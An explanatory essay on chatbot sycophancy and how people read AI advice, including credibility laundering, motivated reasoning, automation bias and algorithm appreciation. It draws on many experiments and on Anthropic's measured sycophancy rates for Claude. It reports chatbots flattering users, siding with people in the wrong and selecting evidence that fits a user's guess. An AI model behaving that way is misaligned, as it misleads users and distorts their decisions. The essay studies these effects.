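A chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Ye and colleagues did not count it as sycophancy when a chatbot agreed with an accurate belief or switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after a user objected. The chatbot ought to revise its view of the attendance figures if the official points out that a flood closed the building for half of the spring term, but it has no reason to if she only says that she is disappointed with its answer.

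Counting every change of answer as sycophancy would therefore exaggerate the problem. According to a summary by Batista and Griffiths, Fanous and colleagues, who built SycEval, reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent.

Agreement with opinions is harder to test because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Atwell and colleagues proposed measuring how much further a model moves towards the user's view than Bayes's rule justifies. Suppose the file alone gives a 20 per cent chance that the programme is failing, and the official says that it is. If people in her position are right 70 per cent of the time, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the chance should rise to 37 per cent. A model that raised its estimate to 80 per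 cent would be sycophantic, while one that stayed at 20 per cent would be ignoring somebody who knows the programme.

But even a justified change misleads her if she reads the answer as a second opinion. The rise from 20 to 37 per cent came entirely from her own opinion, so if she treats it as further support, she counts that opinion twice.

### How true statements can mislead

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets that matched their guess, such as 8-10-12. They were always told that these sets fit, because the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, although 21 eventually found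 it.

Testing examples that fit a guess works well when what one is looking for is rare. It misleads when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then comes back positive.

A chatbot can cause the same problem even if the user has no bias of her own. Batista and Griffiths consider a user who has seen some evidence d₀ and tells a chatbot her hypothesis h*. An unbiased chatbot would give her the next piece of evidence, d₁, as the world produces it. An agreeable one chooses d₁ as if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates by Bayes's rule as though nobody had selected the evidence. If users pick their hypotheses in proportion to how much they believe them, then averaged over all the hypotheses and examples,

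E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average belief in a hypothesis h after the chat, and the right side is the belief before it. They are equal because the overall chance of being shown d₁ is also the denominator in Bayes's rule, so it cancels. The users learn nothing as a group, even though each one keeps receiving evidence that fits her own hypothesis and becomes more certain of it.

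Suppose a hundred officials each think there is a 60 per cent chance that a programme is failing, when in fact it works. Sixty tell the chatbot that the programme is failing, and forty tell it that the programme is working. The chatbot gives each official five true facts from the file, typically four that fit what the official said and one that doesn't. If each fact shifts the odds by a factor of four, the sixty end up 99 per cent sure that the programme is failing, and the forty put the chance at about 2 per cent. The average is still about 60 per cent. If the chatbot had instead drawn facts at random from a mostly favourable file, nearly all hundred would have moved towards the truth. If all hundred had told the chatbot that the programme was failing, which they each thought more likely, most would have ended up nearly certain of that false conclusion.

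Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's task. Here the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and the chatbot, running GPT-5.1, supplied the new examples. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. All the groups started from 2-4-6, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose what came next:

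| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they rightly became much less sure of their guesses, while users of the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident.

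The researchers hadn't registered the comparison behind the fivefold difference in advance, though chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that large. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, but counting all of them as failures would lower the group's success rate only to about 25 per cent. In one planned comparison, examples that broke the guess did not help significantly more than examples that fit it. This may be because an example like 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but not "increasing even numbers". If so, an official who tells her chatbot to argue against her may still miss what she would see in a random sample of the file.

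The task took about five minutes and nobody cared about the rule, so the result may not carry over to beliefs that people hold strongly. The ordinary chatbot also may not have been agreeable in the usual sense. It may have interpreted the prompt as a request for more examples of the pattern the participant had described, though the effect on the participant would be the same.

A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. Praise therefore did no visible harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot. This fits an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that separated praise from one-sided facts. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, praise mainly made people enjoy the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. An official who asks for a dry, unflattering tone may therefore be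 removing the less harmful of the two.

### Questions people write for themselves

Participants in the number task had to tell the chatbot their guess, but users outside the laboratory can ask whatever they like, and many ask fairly neutral questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people wrote search terms on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy. A rater judged that between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction correlated only weakly with the writer's existing belief (0.13 to 0.24).

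Slanted questions affect what people believe afterwards. In another of the studies, 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The researchers assigned the queries at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime ended up about half a standard deviation apart, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of beliefs within a group.

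Few people seem to choose search terms that favour their beliefs deliberately. When Leung and Urminsky asked 713 people why they had chosen their search terms on the health effects of a food or drink, 8 per cent said they wanted to confirm what they believed. Others may not have admitted to this or even noticed it, but the link between belief and search term was almost as strong among them. In a small study of 130 people, those who searched Google a second time held on to their earlier beliefs at least as much as those who searched only once.

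Narrow questions explain only part of why beliefs persist. In a Google study of 751 people, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards when people chose their own search terms, and a 0.55-point difference when everyone used the same balanced term. Over half of the initial difference remained even after a balanced search, so better questions alone would not make the official open-minded.

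Chatbots may encourage more one-sided questions than search engines do. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a controversial topic such as student debt, using either web search or a chatbot built on a GPT-4 model. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of documents. On a measure of how far queries favoured the user's existing view, web searchers scored 1.5 per cent and chatbot users 15 to 16 per cent. However, the groups didn't differ in how much their attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were, possibly because the chatbot gave balanced answers even to one-sided questions.

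In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased some of the chatbots towards the user's view, and the score rose to 43 per cent. An agreeable answer seems to prompt another question that leans towards the user's view, which gets another agreeable answer. Users noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but they didn't rate one biased in their favour as significantly more slanted than the neutral one. An official who relies on her sense of whether a chatbot is fair would probably miss a bias towards her own view, which is the bias that matters most to her memo.

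### Hearing that you were right

The largest experiments on agreeable answers concern personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts on which the forum had decided against the writer. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average. The forum's own rate of siding with the writer is zero because the researchers chose the posts this way, but they report that the result held up with other human judges.

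In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and they were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The effects on how right people felt were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. In one of these, agreement had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

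These experiments included no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. A quarrel with a friend also differs from an evaluation of a literacy programme, where the official has figures to check. But like someone describing a quarrel, she has given the chatbot only her side and is more likely to return to one that agrees with her.

### How often it happens in use

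Most of these figures come from tests with prompts that researchers wrote, but Anthropic has also published rates from real conversations with its Claude models. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It judged Claude sycophantic in 9 per cent of these. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the 38,000 conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate across the other topics was about 7 per cent.

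Anthropic produced these numbers with its own classifier, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the conversations, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. The grading criteria were whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, none of which directly covers leaving out inconvenient evidence. Anthropic also excluded requests for objective information, so the sample wouldn't include the official's request for an assessment of the programme. The rate for such requests could be higher or lower than 9 per cent.

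Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9 per cent of the others. Pushback may well cause some of this difference, but the topic may also explain part of it, because users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude was unusually agreeable.

Models can also resist pressure to agree with users. When one user asked whether some text messages were clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but it also mentioned the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier. Another user asked Claude Mythos Preview to estimate their intelligence from their writing, and it declined because it had too little evidence.

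Anthropic had trained both newer models on invented relationship conversations that imitated how users push back. In a test on real conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other topics too. But Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so a new model that was sycophantic in different situations would have looked better even if it was just as sycophantic overall.

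OpenAI also reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Ye and colleagues report that the model was still substantially sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark when people asked it for advice.

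## Experiments on readers who prefer one answer

Even if a chatbot doesn't tend to agree with its users, the official and a defender of the literacy programme can read the same output and reach opposite conclusions. Psychologists studied this kind of motivated reading long before chatbots existed, mostly by showing the same evidence to people who disagreed.

### The same evidence, read by both sides

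*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers showed two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported the death penalty while the others opposed it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found none. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method produced which result, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the outcome.

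Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and thought its procedures were better. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, in which people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. The students also reported becoming more sure of their original view, although the two studies together favoured neither side.

Later research supports biased assimilation better than it supports this last finding, known as polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarisation they observed on capital punishment was in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that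 unwelcome information pushes people further the other way. An official who dislikes an AI analysis will therefore probably move slightly towards its conclusion or not change her view.

People also demand more evidence for bad news than for good news. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it changed colour. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never did. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad result took longer to accept that the test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* discusses the experiment as an example of when people stop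 looking for information.

Kunda (1990) proposed an explanation for such results in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. People who want a certain conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, and they adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that wanting a different conclusion would have brought different facts to mind. On this account, people sometimes fail to build a case for what they want to believe, and so don't come to believe it. A chatbot may make such failures less common, because it can build the case for them.

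Wanting to be accurate can reduce the bias. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully and relied less on first impressions. But this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. If the director tells the official only after she has read the assessment that she will have to defend her reading of it, the warning will probably come too late to reduce the bias.

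### Officials, police officers and doctors

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands use algorithmic advice in public decisions. In their first study, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and told the rest that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations.

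Their second study, with 904 people, had the same null result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

They then ran the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but checking it would require repeating the study when no such scandal is recent. Selective adherence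 may also be weaker among civil servants.

The experiments that found no automation bias compared an algorithm with an expert, so they would not have detected bias in people who trusted both too much. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), still describes automation bias as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration.

Several studies have found that professionals trust AI advice more when they already agree with it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing). A mock AI system predicted where the offenders would flee, and the officers chose which of two locations to close off. Earlier interviews with police had shown which location officers would favour. ATM robbers, for example, usually leave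 by motorway in a fast car.

The officers rated the AI's advice about 0.4 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale when it matched this professional judgement, and those who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. But if robbers usually take the motorway, an officer has good reason to doubt an AI that recommends another route. Selten and colleagues used invented crimes with no true escape route, so the experiment could not show whether the officers were wrong to distrust the advice.

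Results from medicine are similar. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more likely to trust and accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own assessment of the patient. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they stuck closer to the AI's advice when it mirrored their own errors. There was a right answer, so the agreement clearly did harm. But the pathologists probably didn't prefer one answer, since they had no reason to hope for 40 per cent tumour cells over 30. They seem to have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation, as anyone might who assumed that the AI made different mistakes from theirs.

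Suppose the official answers 100 yes-or-no questions about programmes and gets 70 right, while an AI gets 80 right and its errors are unrelated to hers. They agree on 62 questions, and both are right on 56 of these. On the other 38, the AI is right on 24 and she is right on 14. If she adheres selectively, following the AI only when it agrees with her, she still gets 70 right, so the AI has improved none of her answers. Yet she can tell the director that AI analysis supported her on 62 of them.

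Now suppose she is an expert who would get 90 right without help. She and the AI disagree on 26 questions, and she is right on 18 of them, so she should ignore the AI whenever it contradicts her. The less accurate official did the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on an AI when it is correct and disregarding it when it is incorrect. That definition can be used to score people afterwards, but someone reading an output doesn't yet know whether it is correct.

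### Results that complicate the story

People also hold on to their own judgement when they have no obvious reason to dislike the advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw a randomly assigned AI recommendation, either an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise the allocation. Both models were leading ones when the experiment took place in spring 2024.

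About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. If one recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into risky funds than the other, the people who saw it would have ended up with about 15 points more in those funds. Most participants (81 per cent) changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, but only about halfway. A short rationale for the advice made no detectable difference, as with the police officers.

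This kind of discounting preserves disagreements even without any favouritism. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the programme is failing and reads an analysis that estimates 20 per cent. If she moves 37 per cent of the way towards that estimate, she ends up at 58 per cent. A defender who starts at 20 per cent, reads an estimate of 80 per cent and moves by the same proportion ends up at 42 per cent. They still disagree, although both gave unwelcome advice the same weight.

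Choi and colleagues did find one pattern that looks more like motivated reading. Participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the recommended one revised it as much as others did, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation. The researchers asked about this belief only after the decision, so some participants may have adopted it to justify their choice.

Readers may also care about more than the conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma. For someone who puts family first, one recommended family time because being present matters to children. Another gave the same advice, but because turning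 down the promotion now would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help care for the family.

Participants chose the third type of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent. If people mainly wanted to hear the conclusion they favoured, they would have chosen the third adviser least often. An analysis that recommends keeping the literacy programme might therefore get a fairer hearing from the official if it argues from her concern about wasted money.

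The study is weaker evidence against motivated reading than it may seem. Park and colleagues inferred the decision each participant favoured from the questionnaire rather than from their stated preferences, so some people who chose the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it. Choosing an adviser is also different from accepting its answer. When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting one act for them.

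### When it is costly to ignore the advice

A recommendation can also create a preference in a reader who had none before seeing it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who hesitates to release a defendant after an algorithm has recommended jail. If she releases him and he commits a crime, she will be in more trouble than if there had been no recommendation.

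The director of the literacy programme faces a similar choice. Let p be his probability that the programme is failing, after he has taken account of all the evidence, including the AI's. Closing a programme that works costs c₁, and keeping one that is failing costs c₂. The expected cost of closing it is (1 − p)c₁ and the expected cost of keeping it is pc₂, so he should close it if p is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

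With c₁ = 60 and c₂ = 40, this threshold is 60 per cent. Suppose an AI analysis recommends closure. If he keeps the programme and it turns out to be failing, he also faces an audit and embarrassing questions, a personal penalty of Δ = 60. The threshold falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ), or 37.5 per cent. If the analysis instead recommends keeping the programme and he faces the same penalty for wrongly closing it, the threshold rises to (c₁ + Δ)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

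| What the AI recommends | The director closes the programme if his probability that it is failing is above |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 60% |
| Close it | 37.5% |
| Keep it | 75% |

If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the programme is failing, he would keep it without a recommendation but will close it if the AI recommends closure. He may think closing it is the worse decision, but it is the one he can defend.

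This makes selection more harmful. Suppose the official reran the chatbot until it recommended closure, and the director suspects this. He should give the recommendation almost no weight as evidence, so his probability stays at 50 per cent. But the recommendation is still on file, and his scepticism doesn't change what will happen if he ignores it and turns out to be wrong. His threshold therefore still falls to 37.5 per cent, and he closes the programme at an expected loss of 30, when keeping it would have had an expected loss of 20.

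In the model, even an honest recommendation can be worse than none, because it stops people from using what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the largest distortions in hard cases, where an error is likely whatever the decision. They suggest that an algorithm should less often give the recommendation that is risky to ignore, and should sometimes answer "don't know". But the size of Δ is an assumption, and it could be close to zero in an office where nobody checks whether managers followed the AI.

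### Bias or reasonable doubt

Critics in the 1970s argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning had another explanation. As Kunda describes the objection, people may draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, whether or not they want them to be true.

The objection is serious because prior beliefs should affect how people read an output. Suppose one programme in 100 is fraudulent, and an AI correctly classifies 90 per cent of fraudulent programmes and 90 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 programmes, it will flag 9 of the 10 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones. An official who dismisses a flag on her favourite programme is probably right, since only about 8 per cent of flagged programmes are fraudulent. Somebody who assumes the flag is correct is making an error psychologists call base-rate neglect, which means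 giving too little weight to how common something is.

Surprising output should also lower a reader's opinion of its source. Suppose the official has good grounds for putting the chance that the literacy programme is failing at 80 per cent. She knows little about the chatbot, so she thinks it equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or useless (right half the time). If its answer is that the programme is failing, she should raise the chance that the chatbot is good from 50 to 60 per cent, and if its answer is that the programme works, she should lower it to 34 per cent. An unbiased reader would therefore rate the chatbot higher when its answer matched her view, as the police officers and psychologists did.

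What she then believes about the programme is more revealing. This chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Her confidence that the programme is failing should rise from 80 per cent to 90 if it says "failing" and fall to 63 if it says "working". If she multiplied her odds by 2.3 after the welcome answer but divided them by only 1.2 after the unwelcome one, she would be treating the two answers unequally. Experimenters have to compare changes in odds rather than percentage points, because even an unbiased reader who starts at 80 per cent moves up 10 points or down 17.

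If the official consulted two such chatbots and they disagreed, she should put the chance that the one agreeing with her is good at 55 per cent, and the other at 26 per cent. She should still be exactly 80 per cent sure that the programme is failing. For the same reason, reasonable readers can rate the two studies in the death-penalty experiment differently, as the students did. Becoming more certain after seeing one study on each side is much harder to justify, and that is the finding later research has had most trouble reproducing.

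To test whether motive affects readers' estimates, an experiment has to change what readers want without changing what they know. A researcher could randomly promise half the participants a bonus if a committee closes the programme, and the other half a bonus if the committee keeps it. Everybody would read the same AI analysis and estimate the chance that the programme is failing, with an additional reward for accuracy. Random assignment makes the two groups' prior beliefs similar on average, so a clear difference between their estimates would have to come from which bonus they were promised. The committee must not see the estimates, or participants would have a reason to lie.

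A third group could learn about its bonus only after reading the analysis. If its estimates were just as slanted, the bonus would be affecting what people report rather than how they read. The researcher should also record everyone's beliefs beforehand and tell them how often the AI is right. The researcher can then calculate how far an unbiased reader's beliefs would shift. Some participants should think about the programme without reading any analysis, because thinking about a topic can itself change people's attitudes.

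None of the experiments on algorithmic advice described above did all this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc randomly varied the teacher's ethnicity and showed that it affected how people used the advice, but a stereotype can be a sincere belief as well as a preference. The saliva test came closer, because Ditto and Lopez decided at random who would get bad news. But most healthy people would be surprised to learn they had a dangerous deficiency, which is a good reason to repeat the test. A researcher could deal with this by telling some participants that the deficiency is common. If those who expected the bad result still repeated the test more often than those who expected a good one, surprise could not be the reason.

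## Experiments on the credibility and cover an AI source gives

In her memo, the official tells the director that "an AI analysis of the programme file found poor value for money". She could have written "I think the programme is poor value", so credibility laundering helps her only if citing the AI does something that stating her own opinion doesn't. It might make the director more likely to believe the claim, or make him think that two separate sources agree, the official and the AI. It might also protect them both from blame if closing the programme turns out to be a mistake. The evidence differs for each of these effects, and the memo can have one without another.

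### Why people might believe a machine

The usual explanation for an AI source's credibility is that a chatbot has no budget to defend and no career to advance, so people assume it has no reason to slant its answer. They may forget that the person who wrote the prompt did have a reason. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels, an adviser's agreement had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

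Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, adds two more explanations. Many readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of truth, and they trust an answer more if it appears inside a tool they already use for work, such as a search engine or a document editor. The article is an opinion piece with no experiment, but both ideas are plausible.

Numerical precision may also add credibility. If a colleague says the classes cost £2,314 per successful student, she has probably worked it out, whereas "about £2,000" could be a guess. A chatbot can produce either figure just as easily from a misread table, so the director can infer much less from its precision than from a colleague's.

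Most experiments on the subject change only the name of the source or add a label, so they can show whether people trust AI more, but not why.

### Trusting the algorithm, until it errs

The best-known evidence that people prefer machines comes from before chatbots. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They measured the weight each person gave to the advice as

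(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Everyone in an experiment saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. A score measures how much each person used the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "people" | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" |
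|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the first task the advice was 163 pounds. Someone who first estimated 143 would have moved to 149 if the advice came from other people and to 152 if it came from an algorithm. The difference is modest, but its direction was unexpected. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

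Both descriptions of the advice were true, because the numbers were averages of earlier participants' guesses and taking an average is a simple algorithm. In the song and dating experiments, people who read that "an algorithm" had made the forecast didn't learn that it consisted entirely of human guesses. Participants gave the guesses more weight when the description left out the people who had made them, which is a harmless version of what the official does with her opinion.

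The assumption that machines have no stake can't easily explain this, because strangers guessing a man's weight have no stake either. People probably expected the algorithm to be better at the task. That expectation may be weaker for a chatbot's written assessment, since people most often described mathematics or calculation when Logg and colleagues asked them what an algorithm was.

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had found what looks like the opposite. In their first study, 361 people used business students' application data to forecast how well the students would do, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had watched the model make 15 forecasts and had seen how far off each was. These people had less confidence in the model (about 2.5 on a five-point scale, versus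 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts) and were less likely to choose it.

Participants were wrong to abandon the model, because its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the students' actual results, while their own correlated at 0.16. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform. Seeing the larger human mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

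The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose to rely on the model more often than on themselves. People seem to start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust quickly once they see it make mistakes.

This helps a presenter who selects outputs. The official has seen five answers that contradict each other, which may well have lowered her opinion of the chatbot. The director sees one confident answer and no mistakes, so he is in the same position as the people who trusted the algorithm most. By dropping the other outputs, she has hidden the contradictions that would have made him doubt the one she kept. He may have seen chatbots make mistakes elsewhere, as most people who use them have.

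The preference for algorithms also depends on the person and the task. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) list other cases in which people resist algorithms, including medical decisions and tasks that seem subjective.

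The dating experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the point about subjective tasks, because predicting how somebody else will rate a date has a right answer, while deciding whom to date oneself arguably doesn't. The medical result also needs a qualification. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined the data behind a well-known claim that patients always prefer a human, and found that they did so only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI performed better, they preferred the AI.

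The official's memo contains both kinds of claim. "Sixteen per cent of students dropped out" has a right answer, and the director may trust an AI more than the official to get it right. "Poor value for money" is a judgement, and nobody has a record of how often chatbots get such judgements right. If both appear in one paragraph under the heading "AI analysis", his trust in the number may carry over to the judgement.

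### Chatbots as fact-checkers and authors

In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva et al., 2023), 300 Americans rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They then saw a supposed AI fact-checker's verdict on each statement and could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw a poor explanation (vague, irrelevant or supporting the opposite conclusion), and a third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

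Averaged over the ten statements, 58 per cent of people moved towards a verdict with no explanation, 60 per cent towards one with a poor explanation and 69 per cent towards one with a plausible explanation. Most of the effect came from receiving a verdict at all. In the group given poor explanations, 42 per cent complained about the quality of the advice, yet on most statements the majority of the group moved towards it.

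Good explanations could still move average opinion from the correct side to the wrong one. Three of the five statements with a wrong verdict had average ratings on the correct side beforehand. A plausible explanation moved all three averages to the wrong side, while the verdict alone moved none of them there. A chatbot's ability to write a convincing case can therefore matter when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

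Every group got its advice from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people trusted the verdicts because they came from an AI. People might have changed their answers just as much if the advice had come from a doctor or an anonymous website. They also had little reason to resist the advice, since nothing depended on their answers and few people have strong feelings about such statements.

Politics is a harder test. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Beside each headline, some people saw a credibility assessment from ChatGPT, some a political-bias rating from the news service GroundNews, some a GroundNews rating that the researchers had reversed, and some no rating.

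Despite the paper's title, GroundNews raised the perceived accuracy of the headlines slightly more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT had the larger effect on whether people would share them. It also worked about equally well across the political spectrum, whereas conservatives gave GroundNews less weight than liberals and moderates did. Hoq and colleagues take this as a sign that people see ChatGPT as more neutral. That may be right, but the two sources also provided different information, since GroundNews rated political bias and ChatGPT assessed accuracy. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have had to show the same assessment under both names.

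The reversed ratings also raised average perceived accuracy compared with no rating, so an official-looking label seems to have this effect regardless of its content.

Naming an AI as the author of a text, rather than as its checker, tends to lower the text's credibility. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, formatted like a BBC News page. For about half of the readers, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for the policy didn't differ detectably from the other readers'.

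Wang and colleagues had an unusually good sample, drawn at random from British addresses, whereas most earlier experiments had used volunteers. Several of those experiments found that an AI label lowers perceived accuracy or quality, and others found no significant effect. Wang and colleagues ran their survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. They expected that explaining the technology first would make readers more suspicious of the label, but the explanation reduced the label's effect. That effect may therefore have shrunk as people have become used to chatbots.

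These results depend heavily on what people compare the AI with. An algorithm did better than other members of the public in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, but no better than a human expert in the Dutch experiments on teachers' performance. ChatGPT did worse than an unnamed writer on what looked like a BBC page. The official's audience would compare the AI with the official, who has wanted to close the programme for months. None of these experiments compared an AI with a person who had an obvious interest in the answer, which is where a supposedly neutral source should help most.

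### Agreement that looks independent

The AI's name can help the official even if the director trusts chatbots less than he trusts her. Suppose he has no view about whether the programme is failing, and she tells him that it is. If people in her position are right 70 per cent of the time, he should now be 70 per cent sure. Then he reads that an AI analysis reached the same conclusion. He thinks AI is right only 60 per cent of the time, but if he treats it as a separate source, he multiplies his odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and ends up 78 per cent sure.

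But if she reworded the question until the chatbot agreed with her, he has counted her opinion twice and should have stayed at 70 per cent. He could make this mistake with any source he considered more accurate than chance, so a survey showing that people distrust AI is not much reassurance.

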